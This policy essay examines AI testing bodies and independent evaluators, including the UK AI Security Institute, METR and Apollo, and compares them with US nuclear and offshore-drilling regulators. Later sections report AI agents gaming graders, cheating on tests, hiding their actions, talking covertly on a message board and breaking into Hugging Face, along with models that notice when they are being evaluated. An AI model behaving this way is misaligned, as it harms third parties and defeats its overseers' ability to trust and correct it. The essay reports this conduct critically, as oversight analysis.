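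The AI Security Institute also continued its research on persuasion, although this comes close to the free-speech questions that the government had ruled out. It published large experiments in the journal *Science* on how conversational AI persuades people, and The New York Times reports its finding that chatbots can shift political opinions. The institute's cyber researchers found that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

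It is harder to tell whether the amount of work has changed. The AI Security Institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, but a later count would not mean much by itself, for the same reason that Blau's count of interviews did not. Before it moved to another ministry in 2026, the institute reported more than £15 million in research grants. It had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, and in October *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) referred to "over a hundred" technical experts.

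The government continued to fund the institute after the name change. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center, puts the institute's allocation in the 2025 spending review at about A$460 million. The New York Times reports £360 million, or about $480 million, but does not state the period it covers. That sum would last five to six years at the $80 million to $90 million a year implied by comparisons with the American center. The institute may receive more, because a recent Budget provided a combined £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of public services. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not give the institute's share.

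### Access to American models

No British law requires companies to let the institute test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill. Companies have some reason to cooperate, since the institute finds flaws that they can fix before an attacker uses them. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

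The arrangement failed in September. Early that month, Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two GPT-6 models. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them.

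*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had also helped to stop the American center's public reports. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official also told Politico that "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

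The administration soon gave way. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a Telegraph report of October 11 that companies could share models with the institute again. The next day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which is the time between the two press reports, but the institute had already been without Mythos 5.1 for at least two weeks when the first report appeared.

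In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the companies held the resource but were less free to control it than they appeared, because the US government, to which the institute does not answer, could tell them what to do with it. A British law on access would not fully remove this problem. If it made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, companies would have a reason to argue with the US government, but they might also delay releasing their models in Britain.

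The institute's dependence does not prove that it has softened its findings, and its public disagreement with Anthropic later in October suggests that it has not. They disagreed about why the company's newer models had behaved better than Mythos 5 in the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) gives the two possible explanations as better training and the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

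### The sponsor and the staff

Until July 2026 the institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promoted AI as a source of growth. Burnham, who became prime minister that month, broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption moved with it. A new AI Taskforce was to "unlock the opportunities" of AI for growth and public services. The institute therefore has a more powerful sponsor that also promotes the use of AI.

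The government also invests in AI companies. In a June debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords about £500 million for British AI firms and named two developers that had received investment. In September the government made Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The appointments bring the institute's knowledge to the people who set AI strategy, but they also tie one of its leaders to that strategy.

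There is no public sign that ministers have suppressed a finding. Burnham asked the institute to publish its November letter. But the letter's warning suited a prime minister who wanted AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His request is therefore weaker evidence of how the government would treat a finding that embarrassed it, such as a serious flaw in a model that ministries already use.

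The institute needs former AI company staff because few other people know how the companies' models work. The New York Times reports that the institute's staff, apart from senior leaders, earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many turned down multimillion-dollar packages from the companies. Some call the job a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. People who give up that much money probably care about the institute's purpose, but they may also want to work for one of the companies later. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute, to avoid a conflict of interest.

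### What happens to the findings

The institute reports the flaws it finds to the company that made the model, which tries to fix them and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the annual report of the department that formerly sponsored the institute, write that it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment evaluations. The testing seems to have an effect, though most of the evidence comes from the institute and that department.

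The institute publishes some of its research but keeps much of it private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. The New York Times does not say who decides what stays private, or whether a company can block publication. The institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train their best models, which limits what they can conclude from a test.

No public evidence shows a company delaying a release because of the institute's findings. In the Lords debate, a peer said that Anthropic had released Mythos and Fable even though the institute had found ways around their safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for producing dangerous substances. The minister did not dispute this, and replied that the government had advised British companies and regulators on how to protect themselves. Anthropic may have fixed some of the flaws before the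 launch. An American export control, imposed days after the release, took the models offline.

### The promised law

A statutory footing would give the institute a purpose and powers set by Parliament. Before the name change, ministers seemed to be moving towards one. A government statement published by the UK Parliament referred to a commitment, made in Labour's manifesto and the 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation. The commitment was to place "binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most powerful systems and to give the institute a stronger role.

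Ministers then stopped repeating the promise. When an MP asked about statutory powers for the institute in July 2025, Feryal Clark answered in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". When asked about binding functions that October, Lloyd described the institute's research. In the Lords debate of June 2026, a peer proposed a power to delay or prevent dangerous launches, and the minister again pointed to sector regulators.

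A medical regulator knows more about hospitals than the institute does. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous before any regulated sector uses it, and no sector's regulator controls its release.

The government has become more open to legislation since then. In October 2026 Narayan, now in the cabinet, promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the Cabinet Office said it would consider using a cybersecurity bill to protect essential services against loss of control. Neither commitment gave the institute any powers. At the end of November Burnham was still offering companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, and they could decline it. More than two years after the King's Speech, a prime minister can still rename, move or redirect the institute without a vote in Parliament.

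### Protection or narrowing

On a sympathetic reading, ministers changed the name to protect the institute's mission. The new British government wanted growth, and the Trump administration, which had taken office a few weeks earlier, disliked AI safety rules. "Security" was easier to defend to both. The institute's later work fits this reading, because research on loss of control and persuasion continued under the new name. This does not prove the motive, which no minister has admitted, and the new name did not prevent the loss of access in September 2026.

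Critics saw the institute's focus as narrowing. AI Now, a research institute critical of the AI industry, interpreted the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward military and national-security uses. The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds, in *Artificial Intelligence*, told the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualized images. That is a fair objection to relying on testing alone, but a wider remit would not have helped much, because the institute cannot stop a launch. The government responded to such images with a ban.

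The critics have a stronger case on bias. The 2025 announcement named no other body to deal with it. The Cabinet Office's account of the 2026 reorganization lists online safety and disinformation under the culture department and does not mention bias in AI. Regulators can still act on bias in their own sectors, and they can examine the data that biased decisions leave. A specialized institute is therefore defensible as long as somebody else has the duty and the skills to examine that data.

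Excluding bias was an open and fairly small change to the institute's mandate. The rest of its work still matches its purpose, so the evidence does not support goal displacement. But the AI Security Institute describes that purpose as "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks. It could achieve this even if governments understood the risks, did nothing, and the risks grew.

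Uncertain access may also push the institute toward other work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help build a British industry of firms that test and check AI. The government thinks this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. They acknowledge that this role would require a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. The institute would then help set requirements for an industry it was also supposed to help grow.

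## Agencies that promoted and policed the same industry

For decades, two American agencies regulated the safety of industries they also had a duty to promote. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both encouraged and licensed nuclear power plants until Congress split it up in 1974. The Minerals Management Service leased the seabed to oil companies and inspected their rigs until the Interior Department split it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. The American AI testing center and the British institute's parent ministry have a similar mix of duties. The record of the two older agencies suggests that separating these duties helps less than supporters hoped, and since 2025 the US government has weakened the separation in both nuclear power and offshore oil.

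### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) three jobs: continue the nuclear weapons program, encourage private companies to develop nuclear power, and protect the public from its hazards. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999*, calls these functions "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Government leaders wanted nuclear power quickly, mostly because they feared falling behind the Soviet Union and Britain. The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC kept threatening to make the agency build reactors itself if private companies were too slow. In 1955 Commissioner Willard Libby warned that "unnecessary regulation" could kill the technology at birth, and Walker describes this as a common opinion in the agency.

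In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers concluded that they had too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that the company would break ground on August 8 and that he would attend the ceremony. The commissioners granted a construction permit on August 2, by three votes to one. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, published in 2010, one of the majority admitted that "we would not ordinarily issue a construction permit" without being satisfied about safety, but feared delaying an important program. Some of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without a significant release of radiation.

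The official history's explanation resembles Warner and Havens's account of intangible goals. A new reactor was visible progress, while safety was a matter of judgment. Officials found it easier to assume that scientists would solve the safety problems in time than that companies would build reactors.

The AEC later concealed bad test results. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a simulated reactor core nine inches long. Steam pressure blocked the water, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break in the system without reaching the core. The model was too unlike a real reactor to prove that real cooling systems would fail, but the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its overseers in Congress. Utilities were pressing it to license plants faster, and it was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder program, to which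 it had already diverted money from safety research. It then issued interim rules on cooling systems before its own task force had finished studying the problem.

The AEC's staff did impose many safety requirements that the industry opposed, and in 1971 the agency proposed limits that would cut permitted radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100. The AEC also isn't a clear case of goal displacement, because promotion was part of its legal purpose. Like the TVA, it favored one stated goal over another. Displacement is hard to prove when an agency has a double mandate, because the agency can justify most of what it does by one half or the other.

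Congressional staff considered separate agencies soon after the 1956 dispute but advised against them, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. By 1973 the AEC itself was asking for separation. President Nixon took up the idea during the energy crisis, partly hoping to license plants faster. President Ford signed the law in October 1974, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*. The law gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and energy research to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

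### The Minerals Management Service

From 1982 the Minerals Management Service leased offshore areas, collected the government's revenue from them, and regulated drilling safety. In E&E News' *Spill panel releases offshore drilling recommendations* (2011), Bob Graham, co-chair of the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill, called that revenue the federal government's second-largest source of income, after income tax. The commission concluded that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling" from its creation, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. The agency's own funding stayed flat during two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by the research consortium ARCUS.

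On April 20, 2010, a blowout at the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon rig and injured 17. Bob Graham, co-chair of the national commission that investigated the spill, said three former directors of the Minerals Management Service had told the commission that revenue consistently took priority over safety. KUNC's *Oil spill commission regulators were outmatched* (2011) reports that he also said the regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules. These are separate problems, since even an agency concerned only with safety would have struggled to regulate deepwater drilling with too few experts.

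There is some evidence of capture too. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *BP and Other Companies Exploited a Regulatory Agency* cites official investigations in 2008 that found illegally close ties between oil company employees and staff of the agency's royalty program. Because that program dealt with revenue, the ties are only weak evidence of capture among the agency's safety inspectors.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar first moved revenue collection to a separate office. The commission's co-chairs, Graham and William Reilly, objected that the remaining divisions still reported to the same senior official, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. In 2011 the department also put leasing and safety in separate bureaus.

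This second separation lasted 15 years. In July 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order recombining the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* keeps the revenue office separate and leaves the safety regulations in force. In it, the department criticizes duplicated management and blames the 2010 disaster mainly on the companies' operational failures, not on the old agency's structure.

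The companies made the errors on the rig, but a safety regulator exists partly to catch such errors. Keeping revenue separate removes only part of the conflict. The commission had blamed the agency's mission of making leasing and drilling easier, and the director responsible for safety now has that mission again. Democratic lawmakers have asked GAO to examine the merger. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, from Rep. Huffman's office, adds that the administration has proposed cutting the two bureaus' staff by a combined 20%.

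### Did separation make the industries safer?

The NRC had existed for just over four years when about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Very little radiation escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was "so preoccupied with the licensing of plants" that it had not given safety primary consideration. If NRC staff labeled a problem "generic", meaning that it affected several plants, they could license each plant without solving it. The safety advisers had asked in 1976 for further study of possible accidents at Three Mile Island. The staff called this a generic issue and licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

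The accident involved another label, "safety-related", which marked the equipment on which NRC staff concentrated their reviews. A relief valve at the plant was not in this class because a second valve behind it could block the flow, and the second valve was not in the class because the relief valve was in front of it. On the day of the accident, the relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The commission concluded that such categories had led the industry to equate compliance with safety. Shortly before the accident, the NRC's main inspector for the reactor had completed an inspection by reading records and interviewing staff, without physically examining any equipment.

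The NRC provides better evidence of goal displacement than anything in the AEC's history. Its only purpose was safe regulation, and nobody had openly changed that, yet its staff treated completed licenses and correctly labeled equipment as if they were safety. Separating regulation from promotion had removed the competing goal but kept most of the old procedures, since the NRC took over the work that the AEC's regulatory staff had done for two decades.

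The NRC improved after the accident. It set stricter requirements for training reactor operators, stationed at least two inspectors at each site, and opened an office to study operating data from all plants. No American commercial power reactor has had a comparable meltdown since. The accident prompted these changes, rather than the separation, although an agency that still had to promote reactors might have resisted them. The NRC also received no applications for construction permits for many years after 1978, so it was under little pressure to issue them.

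The offshore record is even harder to interpret. No blowout on the scale of Deepwater Horizon has occurred in American waters since 2010, but the previous notorious one was off Santa Barbara in 1969. If such disasters happen once in 41 years on average, the chance of 16 years without one is about two in three, even if nothing has improved. New rules on well control and blowout preventers also took effect after 2010, so their effect can't be separated from that of the reorganization. In 2016, the investigation report *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* still called for "more robust and proactive" oversight.

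### Renewed pressure on the nuclear regulator

Industry pressure on the NRC continued after the agency stopped promoting nuclear energy. In 1994 consultants for an industry group called the NRC's policies a "serious threat" to nuclear energy. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues describe the 1990s as the agency's "near-death experience". Some of the complaints had merit, and the NRC's chairman at the time conceded that some rules might cost more than their safety benefits justified.

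The pressure now comes from President Donald Trump, who in May 2025 ordered the NRC to carry out sweeping reforms by the end of 2026 and made it government policy to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050. According to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, the order told the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner. In *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*, three former NRC chairs, Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve (2025), warned that the White House's changes threatened the agency's record as a regulator.

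The NRC is rewriting an unusually large number of rules. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, along with 71 guidance documents, and questioned whether the NRC had studied their combined effect. One proposal would replace the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that a licensing proposal runs to 553 pages. Another proposal would reduce the reporting of non-emergency events, according to *A 'wholesale revision' of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026). The NRC says it aims to make plants easier to build and run without compromising safety.

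Acharya (2026) reports in *'Independence does not mean isolation'* that Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has defended the agency's autonomy but also wants faster licensing to meet the demand for power. The Breakthrough Journal's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC must be independent of the industry but has never been fully independent of the rest of government. Longstreth and colleagues find that the current reforms have improved efficiency but caution that further changes could damage the agency's independence and public confidence.

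Trump gave the instruction openly, so it is closer to a change of mandate than to goal displacement, although only Congress can change the NRC's legal purpose. The new rules are too recent to have a safety record. Statute has kept the NRC a separate agency for half a century, but has not prevented a president from giving it a promotional aim.

### An agency that only investigates

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It does not write safety rules, certify aircraft or promote travel. Congress founded it in 1967, and a 1974 law made it fully independent of the Transportation Department so that it could criticize the department's regulators. One of those regulators, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had a legal duty to promote air travel until 1996, when Congress removed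 that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people.

The NTSB's five members need Senate confirmation and serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. These protections did not stop Trump from removing the vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The board's narrow task also helps it because, unlike the FAA, it has no past decision to defend when an FAA-certified aircraft crashes. The board still depends on manufacturers and airlines for some technical expertise during investigations, but it controls the findings.

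The board publishes its reports, and federal law bars their use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over the wording. It also issues specific recommendations. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to those addressed to it, and the board publishes whether it considers the response acceptable. Anyone can therefore count how many recommendations regulators and companies have adopted.

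This count is more informative than a count of reports, but the board could raise it by recommending only easy changes. The board also cannot compel adoption. The NTSB spent decades calling for automatic systems to prevent train collisions before Congress required them in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people.

### What an AI testing body could copy

An AI testing body could issue numbered recommendations without new legal powers. It could send a developer a list of flaws, ask for a reply by a fixed date, and publish how many the developer had repaired, leaving out details that would help an attacker. Requiring developers to reply would need legislation, as would giving the body's leaders fixed terms. Ministers could move commercial duties elsewhere by order, but their successors could move them back, as Burgum did with offshore leasing. Separating these duties from testing may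 also spread scarce experts across two bodies, which was the objection to dividing the AEC in the 1950s.

The main difference is that the NTSB investigates accidents that have already happened, while an AI testing body has to judge a model before anything has gone wrong. NTSB investigators have wreckage, recorded flight data and decades of earlier crashes to compare, but AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. An AI testing body is more like the AEC's safety advisers in 1956, who had to assess an untried reactor with little evidence. Congress responded to that dispute in 1957 by giving the advisers a permanent legal role, requiring the AEC to publish their reports on license applications, and requiring public hearings. None of these measures depends on a record of past accidents. The AEC disliked them but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it wanted.

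Smaller incidents can also provide warnings if someone studies them. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio interrupted the emergency cooling during an incident. The NRC's published description classed the incident as a valve malfunction and did not mention the operators' actions. In 1978 an NRC inspector tried for about five months to get the agency to act on the problem, and reached two of the commissioners a week before the accident at Three Mile Island. Operators there also reduced the emergency cooling, to a trickle.

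## Independent evaluators that depend on AI companies for access

Independent evaluators of AI work on terms that the developer sets. As a result, they need the developer's permission to investigate and don't control their own findings, unlike the National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates an airline crash.

METR and Apollo Research are among the best-known independent evaluators. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, and became a separate organization in December 2023. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Apollo, a London group founded in 2023, looks for "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aims and hides them from people.

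### How an outside evaluation works

OpenAI had METR test GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement before the model's launch in June 2026. According to METR's summary of the evaluation (METR, 2026), METR could send requests to the final version of the model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

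While such a project is under way, only the METR researchers directly involved know which developer and model they are dealing with, and they use a codename (METR, 2026). Staff who comment on a company must support their comments with public information alone. An evaluator who sees something alarming in confidence therefore cannot simply warn people about it.

METR's main test gives a model software tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. Its estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. METR considered neither figure reliable but still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, partly because of other test scores shared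 by OpenAI, which had also supplied the model.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff then reviewed the summary, and METR needed their approval to publish it. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review did not lead it to change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

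Sato, a METR employee, listed what an earlier review of this kind removed from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI on August 1. Sato said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. METR published the evaluation on August 7, the day OpenAI launched the model. If August 1 was the first time OpenAI saw the results, it had six days to act on them before the launch.

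METR has no power to stop a launch after a bad result. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to "trusted partners" on June 26, according to R&D World, and METR's summary came out the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), its safety report on the whole model family, is dated July 9. OpenAI had limited the first release at the government's request, according to the legal publication Lawfare, so the two-week gap is not evidence that METR delayed anything. METR had also judged the model below the highest danger threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. The one consequence of the cheating was that OpenAI disclosed it too.

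### Income, credits and terms

The evaluators differ in how they earn money and whom they report to. Booz Allen, for example, is a commercial defense and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Booz Allen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Nonprofit | Began under a nonprofit sponsor | Publicly traded company |
| Main income | Donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office | Early grants from Open Philanthropy | Client fees |
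| Money from AI companies | Refuses it | Unclear | Works for paying clients |
| Free access or credits | Accepts both | Accepts access before release | Depends on the contract |
| Publication | Publishes its own reports, after company review for confidential material | Developers often include its findings in their system cards | Reports to the client |

A contractor like Booz Allen doesn't need early access to a model to test a product its client is thinking of buying, and the client has good reason to want to know about faults. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes the firm's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complaining of a "performance-only view of the world". He said many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes insecure code or how much its answers vary with the prompt, which are practical questions for a buyer. A client is less likely to pay for research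 on whether a developer might lose control of its agents, and has no obligation to publish the results.

### Why refusing payment is not enough

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 published model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. METR sometimes tests other models after their release without the developer's help, but ordinary customers don't get a version without safeguards or see the raw chain of thought.

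A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can, without making any threat, leave the evaluator out next time or offer a shorter test and fewer documents. Outsiders would probably never learn why. The evaluator knows this while writing the report. Refusing the company's money does not help, because the evaluator still needs access that it cannot buy elsewhere. Even the British institute, which has government backing, did not evaluate Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

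Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that several companies let METR use their models for free in its research even when it was not evaluating anything for them, and listed this free access among METR's "conflicting incentives". Losing it would make METR's other research more expensive.

Companies also need evaluators to some extent. A favorable report is worth little if everyone knows the evaluator writes only favorable reports, so a company that wants credibility has to tolerate some criticism. An evaluator shut out by one of the several leading developers can also work with the others, though it still can't test the first developer's model.

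METR does publish criticism. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several places. It argued that Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions might be unreliable because the model could tell it was being tested. It also noted minor misbehavior that those tests had missed. But METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Rejecting such a conclusion just before an important launch would test METR's independence much more.

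### Donors

Evaluators that refuse money from AI companies need other funders. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its supporters include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute, so one overseer of AI is helping to fund another. METR has also become stricter about donors. Barnes once wrote that it would accept gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

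Other groups rely heavily on a single donor. The research group Epoch AI studies trends in AI and builds tests of AI ability. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave it more than $26 million in 2026, including $22.7 million in October. Epoch AI would have to shrink or find another source if that support ended. Apollo's early money also came from Coefficient Giving, which had also given money to OpenAI.

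Donors don't control access to models, but they can decide which questions get answered by choosing what to fund. Many donors in this field give because they fear a catastrophe, and they may find an alarming result more interesting than a reassuring one. Companies that want a favorable report exert the opposite pressure. The two pressures don't necessarily cancel out, because an evaluator could please donors by overstating a model's abilities and still say little about a company's failings. There is little public evidence that donors have changed any particular finding.

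### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of that access in unusual detail.

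The two sides agreed on seven questions on July 29. Six were close to questions METR had proposed for such investigations a day earlier, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehavior. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, which left out the agents' use of secret message boards in training since May and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The terms also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs.

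The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. Their first two drafts pointed out problems with the data, and after each one OpenAI invited them back and gave them more data. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

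METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits. Most of these paid for GPT-5.6 Sol to read transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they say they might not have noticed if it had.

They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks they could not complete in the permitted way, and they tried to find out how an automated scorer would judge them so that they could fool it. Many recognized that breaking into Hugging Face was out of bounds, but this rarely stopped them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents disguised some of their actions, mostly in small experiments.

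OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI published its own findings the same day. A casual reader of both reports could easily have missed that the outside researchers had neither seen OpenAI's report nor checked its claims.

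The best evidence of METR's dependence is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on "strong working relationships with companies" and that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. These considerations affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, and the findings were unflattering to OpenAI. But the possible loss of future access still influenced a published report, without OpenAI having to raise it.

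METR wants wider access in future cases, including the ability to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### Staff and personal ties

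In September, Curi reported that one of the investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Critics also singled out some METR staff for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose members have put much of their money and effort into reducing risks from AI.

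METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation was over, and that METR takes no funding from frontier AI companies. The timing means that the investigator's husband held no OpenAI board seat during the investigation, but it leaves open whether he and OpenAI were already discussing one. The funding answer doesn't address the objection, which was not about money. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments. When the conflict is a marriage, the practical options are to disclose it or assign someone else.

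Staff also move between evaluators, companies and donors. Barnes worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before founding METR, and Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Two of Apollo's co-founders went to Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models and uses the results to design models. Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, used to lead the technical AI safety program at what is now Coefficient Giving, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*.

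AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and that former company employees are well suited to evaluating models. They are probably right about the expertise, and the British institute also seeks former company staff for it. But an employee who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to offend it, even if the evaluating organization is secure. Higher pay at AI companies strengthens that incentive, and Barnes writes that the rapid rise in their salaries limits whom METR can hire. Requiring evaluators' employees to wait before joining a company they had assessed would weaken the incentive, but it would also make recruitment even harder.

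### The charge that evaluations help the companies

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction regard evaluators as harmful. They argue that a test for dangerous abilities is useful only if somebody must act on the result, and that no developer has to. Meanwhile, the company can mention an outside evaluation when it launches the model. They also object that testing requires outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the developer should have to show that it is safe. They would rather the money and talent went into campaigning for binding rules.

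Leicht, who wrote *The AI Eval Political Economy* when OpenAI's o1 model was new, is more favorable to evaluations but shares part of this worry. Leicht argued that companies kept releasing models alongside worrying results, and everyone was getting used to it. If those results showed serious present danger, evaluators should have demanded that development stop. If they only showed where the technology was heading, as Leicht believed, presenting them dramatically was a mistake that would damage evaluators' credibility later, because opponents of regulation could point out that evaluators had been worried about o1 and nothing terrible had happened.

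Evaluators would address this part of the problem by giving a clear recommendation with every evaluation, from "don't release this at all" to a release without limits. If evaluators thought making recommendations went beyond their mandate, Leicht would let a separate body make them. Outsiders could then record which warnings companies ignored and which proved wrong.

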